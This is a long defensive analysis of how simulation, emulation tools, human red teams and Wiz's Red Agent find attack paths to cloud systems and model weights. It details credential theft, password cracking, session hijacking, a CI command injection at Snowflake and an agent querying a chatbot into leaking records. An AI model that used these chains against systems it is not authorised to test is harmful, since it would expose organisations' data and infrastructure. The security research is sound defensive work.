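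Replacing an agent's default identity with a custom service account can also create a new attack path. According to Google's setup instructions, the custom account probably needs the Vertex AI User role, which the Ray documentation lists as the minimum for reaching a cluster's public endpoint. If that minimum applies to service accounts as it does to people, an intruder who takes over the agent could connect to a Ray cluster in the same project and run code there. If the cluster still has its default identity, the intruder would get the Custom Code Service Agent's write access to storage, which the agent's old default account did not have.

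This path is an inference from two pages of documentation, so a customer should test it before relying on it. A search that covered both services could find it as soon as the administrator changed the agent's account. The administrator can avoid the problem by keeping agents and Ray clusters in separate projects, or by giving the cluster an account with narrow permissions as well.

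## Replaying attacks on running systems to test detection

A simulation can trace the path from a Ray cluster to 400 buckets, but it can't show whether the company would notice an attacker following that path. Attack emulation can test this because it replays the attack's steps on the running system, which leaves the same log entries as a real attack.

A control may block a replayed step. If the step succeeds, it may raise an alert, leave a log entry that no alert rule matches, or leave no trace because logging was off. A security team can write an alert rule for a step that was logged, but if the step left no trace, the team needs to turn on logging first.

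### How Caldera runs an attack

Caldera is a free emulation program that MITRE launched nearly a decade ago. MITRE (2026) says it is now contributing Caldera to the Apache Software Foundation's incubator for open-source projects. Caldera's central server sends commands to its agents, which are small programs without AI that the tester installs on the target machines.

Each attack action, or ability, carries out one technique from the ATT&CK catalogue. Caldera's *Basic Usage* explains that an ability contains a command for each operating system it supports. The command may have blanks, such as a username or a file path, which Caldera fills with facts it has about the target. A planner decides what to run. With the batch planner, an attack goes like this:

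1. The planner picks every ability that suits the machine's operating system and whose blanks it can fill.
2. The server sends the commands. If several facts fit a blank, Caldera makes one version of the command for each and tries the highest-scoring version first.
3. The agent runs the commands and returns their output.
4. A parser turns the output into new facts, such as the locations of sensitive files.
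5. The new facts may make further abilities possible, so the planner looks again. It stops when nothing is left to try.

The simpler atomic planner runs a fixed list of commands one at a time. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) describes a third planner, which looks ahead. The tester assigns rewards to certain actions, such as copying sensitive files out of the network, and the planner chooses steps that lead towards them.

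A planner can also check whether a step worked before choosing the next one. In an example from Caldera's *How to Build Planners*, the planner tries to gain administrator rights and then looks for a fact confirming that it has them. If it finds none, it collects data at once in case it loses access to the machine.

The loop resembles MulVAL's, except that Caldera adds a new fact only if the command worked on the actual machine. But it covers less, because it has only the facts that the tester supplied and its agents found.

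Caldera's facts can also go out of date during an attack. Damodaran and Rowe distinguish conditions that depend on an earlier step from those that depend on the target's state and those that depend on outside circumstances, such as the time of day. They know of no emulation tool that treats these three kinds of condition separately.

Caldera records each command with its status and output (Caldera, *Operation Results*), and the tester can compare this record with the company's alerts. Without the record, the tester could not tell whether a missing alert meant that the detector missed the step or that the step never ran.

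### Choosing what to replay

An attack-path simulation can supply the list of steps. For the path from the notebook server to the model weights, a test might look like this:

| Step on the path | How to replay it | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the login page | Skip it and install the agent on the server | Nothing about the break-in |
| Take the service account's token | Request a token from the metadata service | Whether any log or alert records the request |
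| List the buckets | Use the token to list them | Whether an alert follows when a notebook does this |
| Copy the weights | Copy a decoy file of the same size | Whether anyone notices the download, and how soon |

The test skips the first step, gaining entry, because Caldera covers only what happens after an intruder is inside, as Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues point out. A penetration tester or a service such as Google's External Exposure has to check that step separately.

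Steps that many paths share are the best ones to replay. All 48,000 paths in the Ray example pass through the theft of one service agent's token on one of two clusters, so the company can replay the theft once on each cluster and learn whether it would notice those attacks at that point. If a control blocks a replayed step that the simulation treats as possible, the company should identify the control and add it to the simulation.

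### Four emulators on the same network

An emulator can reveal a weakness only if it attacks competently. Holm and Helgeson, in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, published in 2026, tested four tools on a practice network of 56 machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Scripts played the part of office workers on some of the machines. In late 2024, the researchers ran 283 tests of six hours each. Every test began with the emulator already in control of one machine, either as an administrator or as an ordinary user, on Windows or on Linux. The averages were:

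| Emulator | Machines found (of 56) | Other machines compromised (of 55) | High-severity alerts per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | 56 | 53 | 9,983 |
| Caldera | 15 | 4 | 8,604 |
| Infection Monkey | 13 | 0 | 8,736 |
| Deep Exploit | 0 | 0 | 9,718 |

Caldera compromised other machines only when it started as a Windows administrator. If the tests were evenly divided among the four starting positions, it compromised about 15 machines in the administrator runs. Going further required combinations of steps, such as collecting passwords on one machine and using them on another by a method Caldera didn't support.

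The comparison favours Lore because Holm and Helgeson's agency developed it and, as they acknowledge, it had been exposed to similar networks before. Caldera's users are also expected to add their own abilities, while the researchers used a standard set of 162. Still, the results show that a failed emulation proves little. A company that tried only Infection Monkey would have seen it fail to compromise any other machine, on a network where Lore compromised 96% or more of them.

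The alert counts are just as easy to misread. Deep Exploit compromised nothing but set off almost as many alerts as Lore, which took over nearly everything. Some of the alerts probably came from ordinary network activity.

### Professionals who try not to be noticed

Scripted emulators usually do little to avoid detection, unlike careful intruders. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that rewarded stealth. Its 52 participants formed 12 teams, nine from security companies and three from academia. Each team attacked its own copy of a 13-machine network with office and industrial sections, starting from a machine in the office section.

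The teams aimed to create an administrator account for the office network and to make an industrial controller cause a simulated chemical spill. They lost points for every alert, and more for severe ones. The organisers had turned off automatic blocking, so the intrusion detection systems could raise alerts but not block attacks. Eight teams achieved the office goal, but only one achieved the industrial goal without being given credentials.

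Four detection products ran in seven configurations. Of the 32 attack techniques that the researchers analysed, 11 raised no alert in any of them.

Before the event, the organisers tested their planned attacks and wrote custom rules for the two open-source products, Wazuh and Suricata. With those rules, both products detected every planned attack. The teams then exploited the same weaknesses with different tools, and the results varied from team to team. One commercial product detected a command run one way but missed the same command run another way. The organisers may not have tested some of the 11 techniques, but Kern and colleagues name one that the detectors should have caught.

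The conditions helped the attackers, who saw alerts almost immediately, could reset the network and try again, and had to document only their final runs. The 11 misses therefore involved attackers who had practised against these particular detectors, which few real intruders can do.

Of the 32 techniques, 21 raised an alert. An intruder who can build a path entirely from the other 11 will raise no alert at all. If intruders instead chose techniques at random, each step would have a 66% chance of detection, and an intruder who needs four steps would have only about a 1.4% chance of going unnoticed, or (11/32)⁴.

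For the three teams examined in detail, between 68% and 95% of Wazuh's alerts were false, partly because it reports ordinary logins as minor alerts. At most 14% of Suricata's alerts were false, although the paper's abstract gives rates above 90% for both tools. The commercial products raised fewer alerts than the open-source ones but also detected fewer attacks.

To show that the attacks were realistic, Kern and colleagues compared them with a US government advisory on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The competition included all 28 of the group's techniques that were possible on the test network. This is modest evidence, because the 28 include things that most intruders do, such as listing user accounts. Damodaran and Rowe also note that real campaigns can last for months, which a short competition can't reproduce.

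### A network where nobody works

StealthCup's network had no simulated employees. This matters most for detectors that learn what is normal and report departures from it. Two vendors of such products declined to take part, saying they needed about 500 devices to establish a meaningful baseline.

Testing on an empty network could make these detectors look better or worse than they are. A detector with no activity to learn from may flag harmless events or miss the attack. If it has learned to treat an idle network as normal, almost anything the attacker does will stand out.

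An AI company should expect the same problem in a copy of its own cloud. Legitimate training and serving jobs read whole files of model weights, sometimes at night. In a copy without those jobs, a thief's download would be much easier to notice than in the real environment. Scripted users like those on the Swedish network help only to the extent that the scripts resemble the company's work.

### What a fixed playbook leaves out

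The attacks that StealthCup's organisers tried beforehand formed a playbook, or set list. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) measured how well detection rules based on a playbook work against other attacks, in this case on language models. A program turned each of 17 test attacks into a rule for a system that monitors logs. When tested on attacks from two public collections, the rules fired on 30% of the AdvBench sample and 14% of the HarmBench attacks. They also fired on 7.7% of harmless activity.

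If one request in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 requests would include 100 attacks. The rules would catch 30 of them at the better of the two rates, and would also flag about 7,700 harmless requests. A company that replayed only the original 17 attacks would have no reason to suspect that the rules miss so many attacks or raise so many false alarms.

Blocking one version of a technique is also weak evidence that the others would fail. ATT&CK divides many techniques into sub-techniques. By Holm and Helgeson's count, Caldera can carry out at least one version of 54% of the techniques but only 38% of the sub-techniques, and a sub-technique can be carried out in many ways. A report may therefore mark a technique as "blocked" after a test of only one command.

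Repeating the test adds little if it always runs the same way. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues found that automated emulations generally produce identical sequences of actions, and wrote Bounty Hunter, a Caldera plugin, partly to vary them. It picks actions partly at random, favouring those with higher rewards, so its route can vary between runs. It still depends on the actions in its library, while AI agents such as Wiz's Red Agent can adapt an attack as they go.

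### Replaying the same attack after a repair

Repeating an identical attack after the defender has changed something is useful because any difference in the result should come from that change. In *COHORT*, Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026) used Caldera this way to test repairs proposed by AI agents. They built three office networks in an emulator that ran real firewall and router software. The agents read a report of an attack, then proposed and applied a change, after which Caldera repeated the attack.

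The researchers measured a change's effectiveness as:

share of attack steps that succeed before the change − share that succeed after it

A change passed if this number was above zero and the compromised machine could still reach another machine and load a web page. The four attacks involved stealing files, encrypting files for ransom, spreading to another machine, and sending data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses.

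In 1,782 attempts, a team of agents with separate roles succeeded 46.7% of the time and a single agent 10.7%. The team's success depended heavily on the kind of change:

| Kind of change | Attempts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict which programs an account may run | 39 | 82.1% |
| Tighten permissions and settings on the machine | 341 | 63.3% |
| Filter traffic at the firewall or router | 139 | 5.8% |

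Many of the failed traffic filters looked correct, and another AI agent had reviewed them. Some were on a device that the attack's traffic didn't pass through, and others came after a rule that had already let the traffic in. These mistakes became visible only when Caldera repeated the attack. An attack-path simulation that treated such a filter as working would show the path as closed.

The test is easy to pass. A change that stopped only the ransom note would pass, even if the attacker still encrypted the files. Some changes removed permission to run a particular program that the attack used, and a live attacker might use a different one. The agents had also read a report of the same attack that was later used to test their changes, so they could tailor the changes to it.

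The check on legitimate work is also narrow. It tests only whether the compromised machine can still reach one neighbour and one website, so a firewall rule that cut a training machine off from its data could pass. Even so, 12% of the agent team's changes failed.

Combining about four repairs cut the share of successful attack steps by 52 percentage points, and further repairs added little. Each attempt by the agent team cost about $0.47 and took two minutes, so a company could afford to repeat an attack after every change to its network. The company would first need an accurate copy of the network, which engineers still have to build largely by hand.

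### Clouds and AI platforms

Caldera's standard abilities run on Windows, Linux and macOS machines, so testing a cloud's own permissions and logs usually requires other tools. Atomic Red Team is a library of small tests, most of which try a single technique. Red Canary, a security company involved in the project, says the library has been extended to Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Stratus Red Team is designed specifically for those three clouds. It creates the resources a technique needs, carries out the technique and then removes the resources. *SkyEye* (2025) rates it highly for testing detection but notes that it doesn't discover unknown attack paths.

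Commercial products work in a similar way. AttackIQ's *Keeping Up with Cloud Security* describes ten new tests for AWS, all of which send real requests to Amazon. One changes the role attached to a function, much as the attacker did in an earlier example to get from a junior developer's stolen account to the model weights. None of the ten involves SageMaker or Bedrock.

Researchers have also replayed cloud attacks to produce realistic logs. *SIR-Bench* (2026) recreates the patterns of 129 real incidents in controlled AWS accounts. A language model expanded these into 794 cases by changing names, regions, times and some techniques, which is one way to test more than a fixed set of attacks. *CTI-REALM* (2026) uses logs from attacks on Linux machines and Microsoft's cloud to test AI agents that write detection rules.

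Caldera has a plugin for AI systems called Arsenal, which MITRE designed to work with Counterfit, Microsoft's tool for attacking AI models. The abilities that MITRE listed in June 2023 include searching a machine for model files, finding its GPUs and gaining access to a model served with TorchServe, a program for running models. These abilities suit a company that runs its own model servers, but a security team would probably have to write its own to replay the published attacks on Vertex AI's default identities.

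### Avoiding damage in production

Automated attacks can do things nobody planned. In the Swedish tests, Deep Exploit launched about 2,000 exploits that failed. On a production system, a failed exploit can crash the program it targets. Infection Monkey probed 65,534 possible addresses on an internal network that Docker, a program for running containers, had set up on one machine. Caldera started about 200 copies of its agent on a single Linux machine and ran the same commands on each. This did no harm on a practice network, but it could slow or stop a weeks-long training run.

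Some tests also weaken a company's defences while they run. One of AttackIQ's scenarios turns off CloudTrail, the AWS service that records requests, so a real intruder active at the time would also go unrecorded.

Caldera lets testers confine an attack to certain parts of a network and approve each command before it runs. Cleanup commands can then undo the attack's changes in reverse order, but they are optional and can't restart a crashed training run or retrieve a file that was sent outside the company. Holm and Helgeson limited their tests to six hours partly because few administrators would want to leave an automated attack running while out of the office.

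A company can therefore try exploits and disruptive steps on a copy, and reserve the production system for steps that change nothing, such as requesting a token, listing buckets or downloading a decoy. A copy is also least informative for those steps, because detecting them depends on how they compare with the company's everyday traffic. A human red team can test whether the staff would respond well to an alert.

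## Human red teams: the CISA assessment of a federal agency

In early 2023, a red team from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) broke into the network of a large US federal agency and kept its access for five months before telling the agency's security staff. CISA, a US government body, is allowed to look for weaknesses in federal systems without giving notice. It worked with the agency to draft a 2024 advisory about the operation, AA24-193A, which does not name the agency.

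For those five months, the team imitated hackers working for a foreign state. It aimed to take over the agency's Windows domain, the set of computers and accounts that the agency manages together, and to find attack paths to other networks. It then spent three months helping the agency's staff work out what they had missed. A few insiders, called trusted agents, knew about the exercise while it was going on.

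The agency had Unix and Windows servers rather than notebooks and storage buckets of model weights, but the red team had to take the same steps as the hypothetical weight thief. It had to get onto one machine, find credentials there and use them to reach a more valuable target.

### An unpatched server and a phished employee

The team entered through a group of servers that ran Solaris, a version of Unix:

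1. It probed the agency's public systems and found a web server with a known flaw in an Oracle application. The agency had failed to patch the flaw for three months. By exploiting it, the team could run programs on an application server behind the web server.
2. Any user of that server could read some old backup files. One contained the scrambled password of a privileged service account, and the team recovered the password with a common wordlist.
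3. Most of the Solaris servers had the same local accounts, so the team could log in to many of them, including high-value assets with no internet access.
4. Some servers had a different password for that account. The team noticed that a security appliance regularly logged in to scan the servers for vulnerabilities, and that it ran an administrative command in an unsafe way. This let the team capture the appliance's password, which opened every Solaris server.

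The team then got stuck because it had no credentials for the Windows domain. It had meanwhile been trying another way in:

1. The team collected employees' names, worked out their email addresses and chose people who often dealt with the public. One of them set off a phishing payload, which gave the team a workstation.
2. In a shared folder, the team found a file of passwords that a former employee had left behind. One of the accounts had administrator rights over the parent domain, and another over most servers. Nobody had changed either password in more than eight years.
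3. With these accounts, the team moved to two servers that the agency used to monitor and manage other machines. From there it reached a jump server, where administrators log in before working elsewhere.
4. When a domain administrator logged in to the jump server, the team took over the session and used it to reach a domain controller, the server that checks everyone's logins. It copied the credentials of the whole domain.
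5. The domain had trust relationships with other federal organisations. The team went through one partner's domain to a second partner, cracked the weak password of a powerful account there and gained access to a machine.

The agency's identity management product blocked common ways of reusing stolen credentials, but the two old accounts were not enrolled in it, so the team could log in with those accounts' actual passwords.

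### Five months without an effective response

The agency's monitoring software detected and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the initial phishing payload. According to CISA, staff did not always read those alerts as part of their daily routine. A bug later caused one of the team's tools to send out 8 gigabytes of data in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not classify the traffic as abnormal.

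The Solaris administrators noticed something odd and investigated for weeks, but they never told the security operations centre (SOC), the staff who watch for attacks. The red team could see them searching for its files, so it reinstalled its software elsewhere. Other defenders ran a suspicious file in a test environment connected to the internet. The file contacted the red team, which learned exactly what was under investigation. Staff also discussed investigations through accounts in the domain that the red team controlled.

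CISA had told the trusted agents about the flawed web server soon after exploiting it. The agency still took more than two weeks to install the patch and did not examine the affected servers thoroughly. Around the same time, exploit code for the flaw became public.

By the time CISA informed the SOC, some logs from the break-in five months earlier were gone because the agency kept them for only 60 to 90 days. Investigators also misjudged when the breach had happened because they trusted file dates that the red team had changed.

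The agency's defenders regularly caught its internal red team, which relied on particular techniques, but a new team using different techniques evaded nearly all their detection rules. Repeated exercises by the same people can therefore be as falsely reassuring as replaying a fixed list of attacks.

### Which links a model could have predicted

CISA does not report running an attack-path simulation on the agency's network. What one would have found is a matter of judgement, based on the data that such programs can read:

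| Link | Could a configuration model have predicted it? | What the red team added |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the web server | Yes, if a scanner reported it | A working exploit |
| Password in an old backup | Only who could read the file | Recognising the file and cracking the password |
| Same account on many servers | Yes, with an inventory of local accounts | Little |
| Password of the scanning appliance | Only what the account could do | Noticing how the appliance ran its command |
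| Phished employee | No, but a model can assume it | Choosing the person and deceiving them |
| Password file in a shared folder | Only who could read the folder | Searching the folder and seeing what the file was worth |
| Management servers | Yes, from recorded rights | Blending in with normal activity |
| Domain administrator's session | Partly, from records of who logs in where | Waiting for the right login |
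| Partner organisations | Only the trust relationships | Trying out accounts that the agency did not control |

A model with accurate data would have included much of this network but could still have reported no path. On the Solaris side, a search from the internet would have stopped at the application server, because the configuration doesn't show that a backup file contains a password. On the Windows side, the search would have stopped at the shared folder. Long paths are especially easy to miss. If a model has a 90% chance of containing each link, independently of the others, it will show a complete five-link path only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

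A security team can work around such gaps by starting the search from a later point in the attack. If the agency had simulated an attacker who already held any one service account, the search could have shown immediately that two neglected accounts led to most of the network. It would not have predicted the password file, but it would have given the agency reason to remove the accounts' excess rights or change their passwords, and either repair would have made the file much less useful.

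The same approach works for phishing. Nydrén and Jagpal write that Google's simulation handles phishing and stolen credentials with "probabilistic reasoning", so a program does not have to predict which employee will click. At this agency, which employee clicked hardly mattered for the next step, because any ordinary user in the domain could look up its accounts and computers. It would matter at a company where only 20 of 1,000 employees can reach the model weights. A skilled red team would study those 20, but a simulation that assigns everyone the same phishing probability would treat them like all other employees.

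Although the web server looks like the easiest link to predict, a simulation that ignores flaws with no known exploitation, as Risk Engine now does, might have left out its flaw when the team exploited it. Exploit code appeared in a popular public toolkit about two weeks later.

A model can also include barriers that do not exist in the real network. While working with the red team, the owners of the Solaris network found that several firewalls were misconfigured or switched off by accident. A simulation based on the intended firewall rules would have shown open routes as closed.

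The table omits the unread alerts and the separate investigations because they were not steps in the attack, but they determined how much time the attackers had. The red team needed a domain administrator to log in to the right jump server, and the agency might have ended the attack before that happened by promptly isolating the machines the team controlled. A simulation like KTH's can estimate how long an attacker needs, but the company has to run an exercise to learn how long its own staff take to respond.

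### Similar attacks on two organisations

In August 2026, CISA published a newer advisory, AA26-237A, on two simultaneous exercises, one at a government services organisation and the other at a water utility. Both exercises reached cloud accounts. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* that both organisations had requested the test.

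At the government organisation, the red team found a web application that still had its default passwords and used it to send phishing emails from an internal address. The team took over four workstations, then the domain, then cloud resources. The SOC received alerts about the activity, but they were of low or medium severity and mixed in with thousands of false alarms. The red team read the SOC's email to check whether anyone had noticed. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that defenders investigated one genuine alert but dismissed it because they could not identify the affected server's owner.

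At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. The staff isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, which cut the red team off. Trusted agents then ran the team's software on another machine to give the team the access it would otherwise have had. From there the team found a service account's password in a plain-text settings file, took over the domain and eventually gained access to every employee's email. Defenders caught the team again on a machine that led towards the utility's control systems.

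Headlines accurately described both organisations as fully compromised, but the utility lost its domain only after insiders had let the team back in. Their help made the exercise more useful. If the exercise had ended when the workstations were isolated, the utility would have learned that its staff responded quickly, but not that a readable password gave control of a domain controller.

The comparison is strong evidence that attack paths alone do not determine the outcome. Both organisations had paths to domain control and to cloud email, and a simulation might well have rated them similarly. But the attacks differed, as only the government organisation's employees received phishing emails from a colleague's domain, and two organisations are too few to establish what caused the difference in outcome. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026)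 attributes the utility's better result to its knowledge of its normal activity and its defenders' authority to act, rather than to its budget. WaterISAC serves the water industry, so it has some reason to favour the utility, but CISA also blamed the government organisation's failure on false alarms and unclear authority.

The utility's fast response on its office network did not protect its cloud. Neither organisation applied Microsoft's Conditional Access, a set of rules about who may log in and how, to its software identities. Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026) reports that CISA's red team has never seen an organisation do so. A program that reads cloud settings could detect this gap without a human tester.

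Other cloud links would have been harder to predict. At the utility, a disabled account owned an application that could read, write and send email for every user. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the team re-enabled the account. A model that treats disabled accounts as harmless would miss this path. It needs a rule that an attacker who controls the domain can re-enable them, a kind of system change that DynaMAL can represent. At the government organisation, the team used AWS keys that never expired. AWS could have listed the keys and what they gave access to, but not the copies in users' home directories.

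The red team also used software to search for paths. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes how the team ran a modified version of BloodHound at the government organisation and mapped the organisation's Microsoft cloud with two similar tools, AzureHound and ROADrecon. Human testers can therefore start with the same kind of graph as a defender's simulation, then read files, deceive people and try things that the graph does not contain.

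### How much does frequency help?

Google argues for simulation on the grounds that human testers are slow, expensive and scarce. According to pandamoose, a human exercise covers only what the team has time for and captures a single moment, while a simulation covers far more at lower cost and sends its findings directly to the tools the security team already uses.

CISA's assessment of the federal agency took eight months and found a few long attack paths rather than every path. A simulation is much better at covering combinations of recorded permissions. Nydrén and Jagpal describe a financial company where an attacker on one cloud machine could use an overprivileged service account to reach a second machine. The second machine's account had administrator rights, which the attacker could use to grant access to a sensitive dataset. People could find this path too, but they are poorly suited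 to checking thousands of machines for similar paths every day.

Testing frequency also matters when permissions change often. After an administrator makes a mistake, the average wait for the next test is six months with a yearly exercise and three hours with a simulation that runs every six hours.

But a simulation will miss what it cannot detect, however often it runs. The two passwords at the federal agency had not been changed for more than eight years. If the file containing them had been there all that time, a simulation run every six hours would have missed it more than 11,000 times, while yearly red team exercises would have had eight chances to find it.

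"Snapshot" is also an odd word for a five-month exercise. The team had time to notice that the scanning appliance connected regularly and to wait for an administrator to log in. A simulation works from recorded data, which may include neither event.

pandamoose concedes that human testers can catch a security team off guard, much as a real attacker would, but treats this as a minor advantage. It accounts for a large part of what the federal agency learned. At least nine of CISA's 16 findings concern how the staff collected evidence, handled alerts, investigated or worked together. No number of simulated attacks would have revealed that the Solaris administrators were not talking to the SOC.

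Human red teams also have blind spots, since each team follows the routes that occur to it and another team may find different ones. In the StealthCup competition, detection results varied even when teams exploited the same weaknesses. If a red team fails to reach the model weights, that shows only that this team did not reach them in the time it had.

Google still employs human red teams. In *The Evolving Role of the Red Team in the Era of Agentic Security*, their head, Fabian (2026), expects attackers to use AI agents that may reach their goal before an analyst has read the first alert. The water utility's 20 minutes was a good result against people but might be too slow against such agents. Fabian recommends that red teams build their own agents, starting with single tasks such as reconnaissance, and use them to test whether defences have to wait for a person's approval.

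### Dividing the work

A company that wants to protect its model weights can use simulation to prepare for a red team. It should first close the attack paths that the simulation finds, because skilled testers are expensive and simulation can already find simple flaws such as a public storage bucket. It can then use the remaining paths to choose the red team's targets, starting with the chokepoints.

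The company should save the simulation's results before the exercise. Otherwise someone may adjust the model afterwards and conclude that it would have found everything. The testers should know the target, but at first they should not see the predicted paths, since they might follow them and not look for others. If the defenders catch the team early, trusted agents can restore its access, as they did at the water utility, so that the team can test the rest of the route.

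Afterwards, the security team compares every link the testers used with the saved results. Each kind of miss needs a different correction:

| What the testers did | Why the model missed it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Found a key pasted into a notebook | It had no data on the contents of files | Search all notebooks for keys and connect each key to its account |
| Captured a scanning account's password | It had no rule for this step | Connect every machine the scanner logs in to with the scanner's account |
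| Came in through a partner firm | The search never started there | Start some simulations from partners' accounts |
| Passed a firewall that was switched off | It relied on the intended rules | Read the firewall's actual state |

Correcting the model can be more useful than repairing the one path the testers took, because the program then applies the correction everywhere. Suppose a scanner logs in to 200 servers with the same administrator password. An intruder who captures it on any one of them can reach the other 199, which gives 39,800 routes from one server to another. If the company gives the scanner a different password on each server, a captured password opens only the server it came from, and the corrected simulation should no longer show any of these routes.

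The simulation can keep checking that the routes stay closed. If the model records which accounts share passwords and an administrator restores the shared password six months later, the next run will show the routes again, long before another exercise. Where the simulation lacks the necessary data, the company needs a different regular check, such as a weekly search for keys in notebooks. The company can also replay the attack steps. According to Expert Insights, CISA's 2026 advisory recommends continuously testing security controls against the techniques its team used.

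The company also needs to test its staff again. During the exercise it can record how long each alert went unread, who had the authority to isolate a machine, and how long that person took to decide. If a training machine stayed connected for six hours because nobody knew who owned it, the company can name an owner for every machine and then have the red team set off the same alert again without warning.

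## Wiz Red Agent: an AI that carries out attacks on production systems

Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, sells Red Agent, an AI agent that breaks into its customers' live web applications. Wiz released it as a public preview in April 2026 and made it generally available in July. Red Agent runs continuously, whereas a human red team might visit once a year. Unlike a simulation, it sends requests to the real systems, so it can find flaws that don't appear in configuration records.

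### How the agent works

Wiz (2026) describes a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. The agent maps the customer's web applications and APIs. It draws on cloud records, technical documentation and a crawler that reads the code websites send to visitors' browsers. The crawler sometimes turns up test services that everyone has forgotten.
2. A language model works out what each request is supposed to do and forms a hypothesis about how an outsider could misuse it.
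3. The agent sends the request to the live application and reads the response.
4. If the application refuses, the agent uses the refusal as a clue to what the application checks, and tries something else.
5. If it gets in, it saves proof and the steps needed to repeat the attack.

One early attack, on a members-only online community, took five minutes. The agent's first request failed with an error about a missing identifier. It found the identifier on the public login page, worked out from the site's code where to put it, and received the full list of members.

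Google's Risk Engine could not have found this path, because it combines only known steps and the decisive step existed only in one platform's code. Such flaws are common. Wiz's *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series* summarises a month of results from about 1,000 environments, in which 54% of the findings involved broken access control, such as a missing login check. Public vulnerability catalogues don't list mistakes in a company's own software, so a scanner that compares version numbers misses them.

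### What the agent proves and what the graph supplies

Wiz's Security Graph records a customer's machines, identities, permissions and data. It helps the agent choose targets, and after a successful attack it shows what an attacker could reach through the application.

In one case, an application running in Google Cloud accepted only links to GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The agent found a way around this restriction, read files on the host and took live service account credentials. Suppose an AI company ran that application under an account that can read its model weights. The evidence for each step would be:

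| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reach the application from the internet | The agent did it |
| Take the service account's credentials | The agent did it |
| List the storage buckets | Permissions recorded in the graph |
| Copy the weights | Permissions recorded in the graph |

This division of labour is sensible because simulations are most likely to get the first break-in wrong. The records used for the later steps can still be misleading. On the Ray cluster, for example, a search of roles alone would have missed that the token's scopes blocked some requests. A tester could resolve this by using the credentials to list the buckets without opening any files.

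Sometimes the agent reaches the data. In one case, it found a public chatbot that accepted any login token, asked what its database contained, and then requested the records. The chatbot returned names and addresses. The graph also showed the machine, role and database behind the chatbot, and so what else an intruder might reach.

A separate module tests passwords and keys that the agent finds in public places. According to Wiz, the module tries each one on the service it belongs to and records what access it gives. All of these attacks start from outside, so they don't show what an employee with a notebook account could do.

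### The Snowflake case

The best-documented attack by Red Agent was on Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data storage. Snowflake runs a disclosure programme that lets outsiders look for and report flaws, and Wiz used the agent to scan Snowflake's public code repositories (Wiz, 2026).

One repository contained an automated job that ran whenever someone reported a problem. The job copied the report's title into a command without sanitizing it, so anyone with a GitHub account could run commands on the machine running the job. That machine held a credential for Jira, which Snowflake uses to track internal work.

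Snowflake merged the unsafe code on June 18, 2026, and Red Agent found and exploited it on June 23. The agent's first attempt failed with a syntax error, but it corrected its input and obtained the credential, which could read engineering, security compliance and bug bounty projects. Snowflake fixed the job the same day and replaced the credential the next day.

GitHub's own security scan had examined the final version of the change, including the unsafe file, and had not flagged the flaw. The job also contained a condition that seemed to limit who could trigger it but was true for everyone. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026) notes that GitHub had publicly warned against this coding pattern in July 2025.

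Wiz at first claimed that Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, had written the flaw. Reporters then traced the unsafe lines to an August 2025 change that GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer, and Wiz amended its post within hours. The correction doesn't affect the discovery, which Snowflake confirmed. But the logs of the attack are not public, so outsiders must rely on Wiz and Snowflake for the details. Wiz says the agent worked without human intervention, but in parts of the walkthrough it writes that "we crafted" the input and refers to "our first attempt", which leaves some doubt about how much the agent did alone.

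The public vulnerability catalogue never listed the flaw, so a simulation that relies on the catalogue would not have found a way in. Five days is much faster than a yearly exercise, but it is still slow if attackers have similar agents, because such an agent could have found the flaw on June 19.

The case provides little evidence about the value of Wiz's graph, because Wiz approached Snowflake as an outside researcher and apparently had no record of Snowflake's internal permissions.

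### No false positives

Wiz's *Red Agent and Claude Opus* reports that the agent scans more than 150,000 web applications and APIs a week, finds over 3,000 high and critical risks, and produces no false positives.

Wiz's weekly figure of 3,000 serious risks would mean the agent finds about 13,000 a month, but the total in Wiz's monthly summary is just over 5,500. The two figures may come from different periods, or the weekly figure may count unfixed flaws again each week. The monthly total averages five or six serious flaws per environment, which is still a lot for applications that many customers had already tested.

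The absence of false positives is plausible, because a list of real customer records is strong evidence of access. But proof of access doesn't show that the access matters. In the CloudLens study, many users could copy sensitive-looking files that turned out to hold synthetic data, so an agent that downloaded them would have proved a real but unimportant exposure.

Proving that some flaws are exploitable also doesn't reveal the ones the agent missed. If an application has 25 exploitable flaws and the agent proves five, it has reported no false positives but missed 80% of the flaws. Wiz reports that 70% of organisations that turned the agent on discovered a high or critical vulnerability they hadn't known about. The other 30% may have had no such vulnerabilities, or the agent may have failed to find them.

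The agent needed three scan runs and 96 iterations for its attack on the application that accepted only GitHub links, so a customer who checked after the first run would presumably have seen nothing.

A company can estimate the number of missed flaws by having human testers examine the same application without seeing the agent's results. Suppose the agent finds 20 flaws and the people find 10, including five that the agent also found. The agent found half of the flaws the people found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 40. The agent and the people found 25 different flaws between them, which leaves about 15 undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because people and agents tend to find the same easy flaws.

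### An exercise on an AI research platform

Independent researchers have measured what AI agents can do against whole networks, although none of the tests below included Red Agent. The test closest to an AI company's situation took place at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers tested several models against a staging copy of their own research platform, which runs on AWS.

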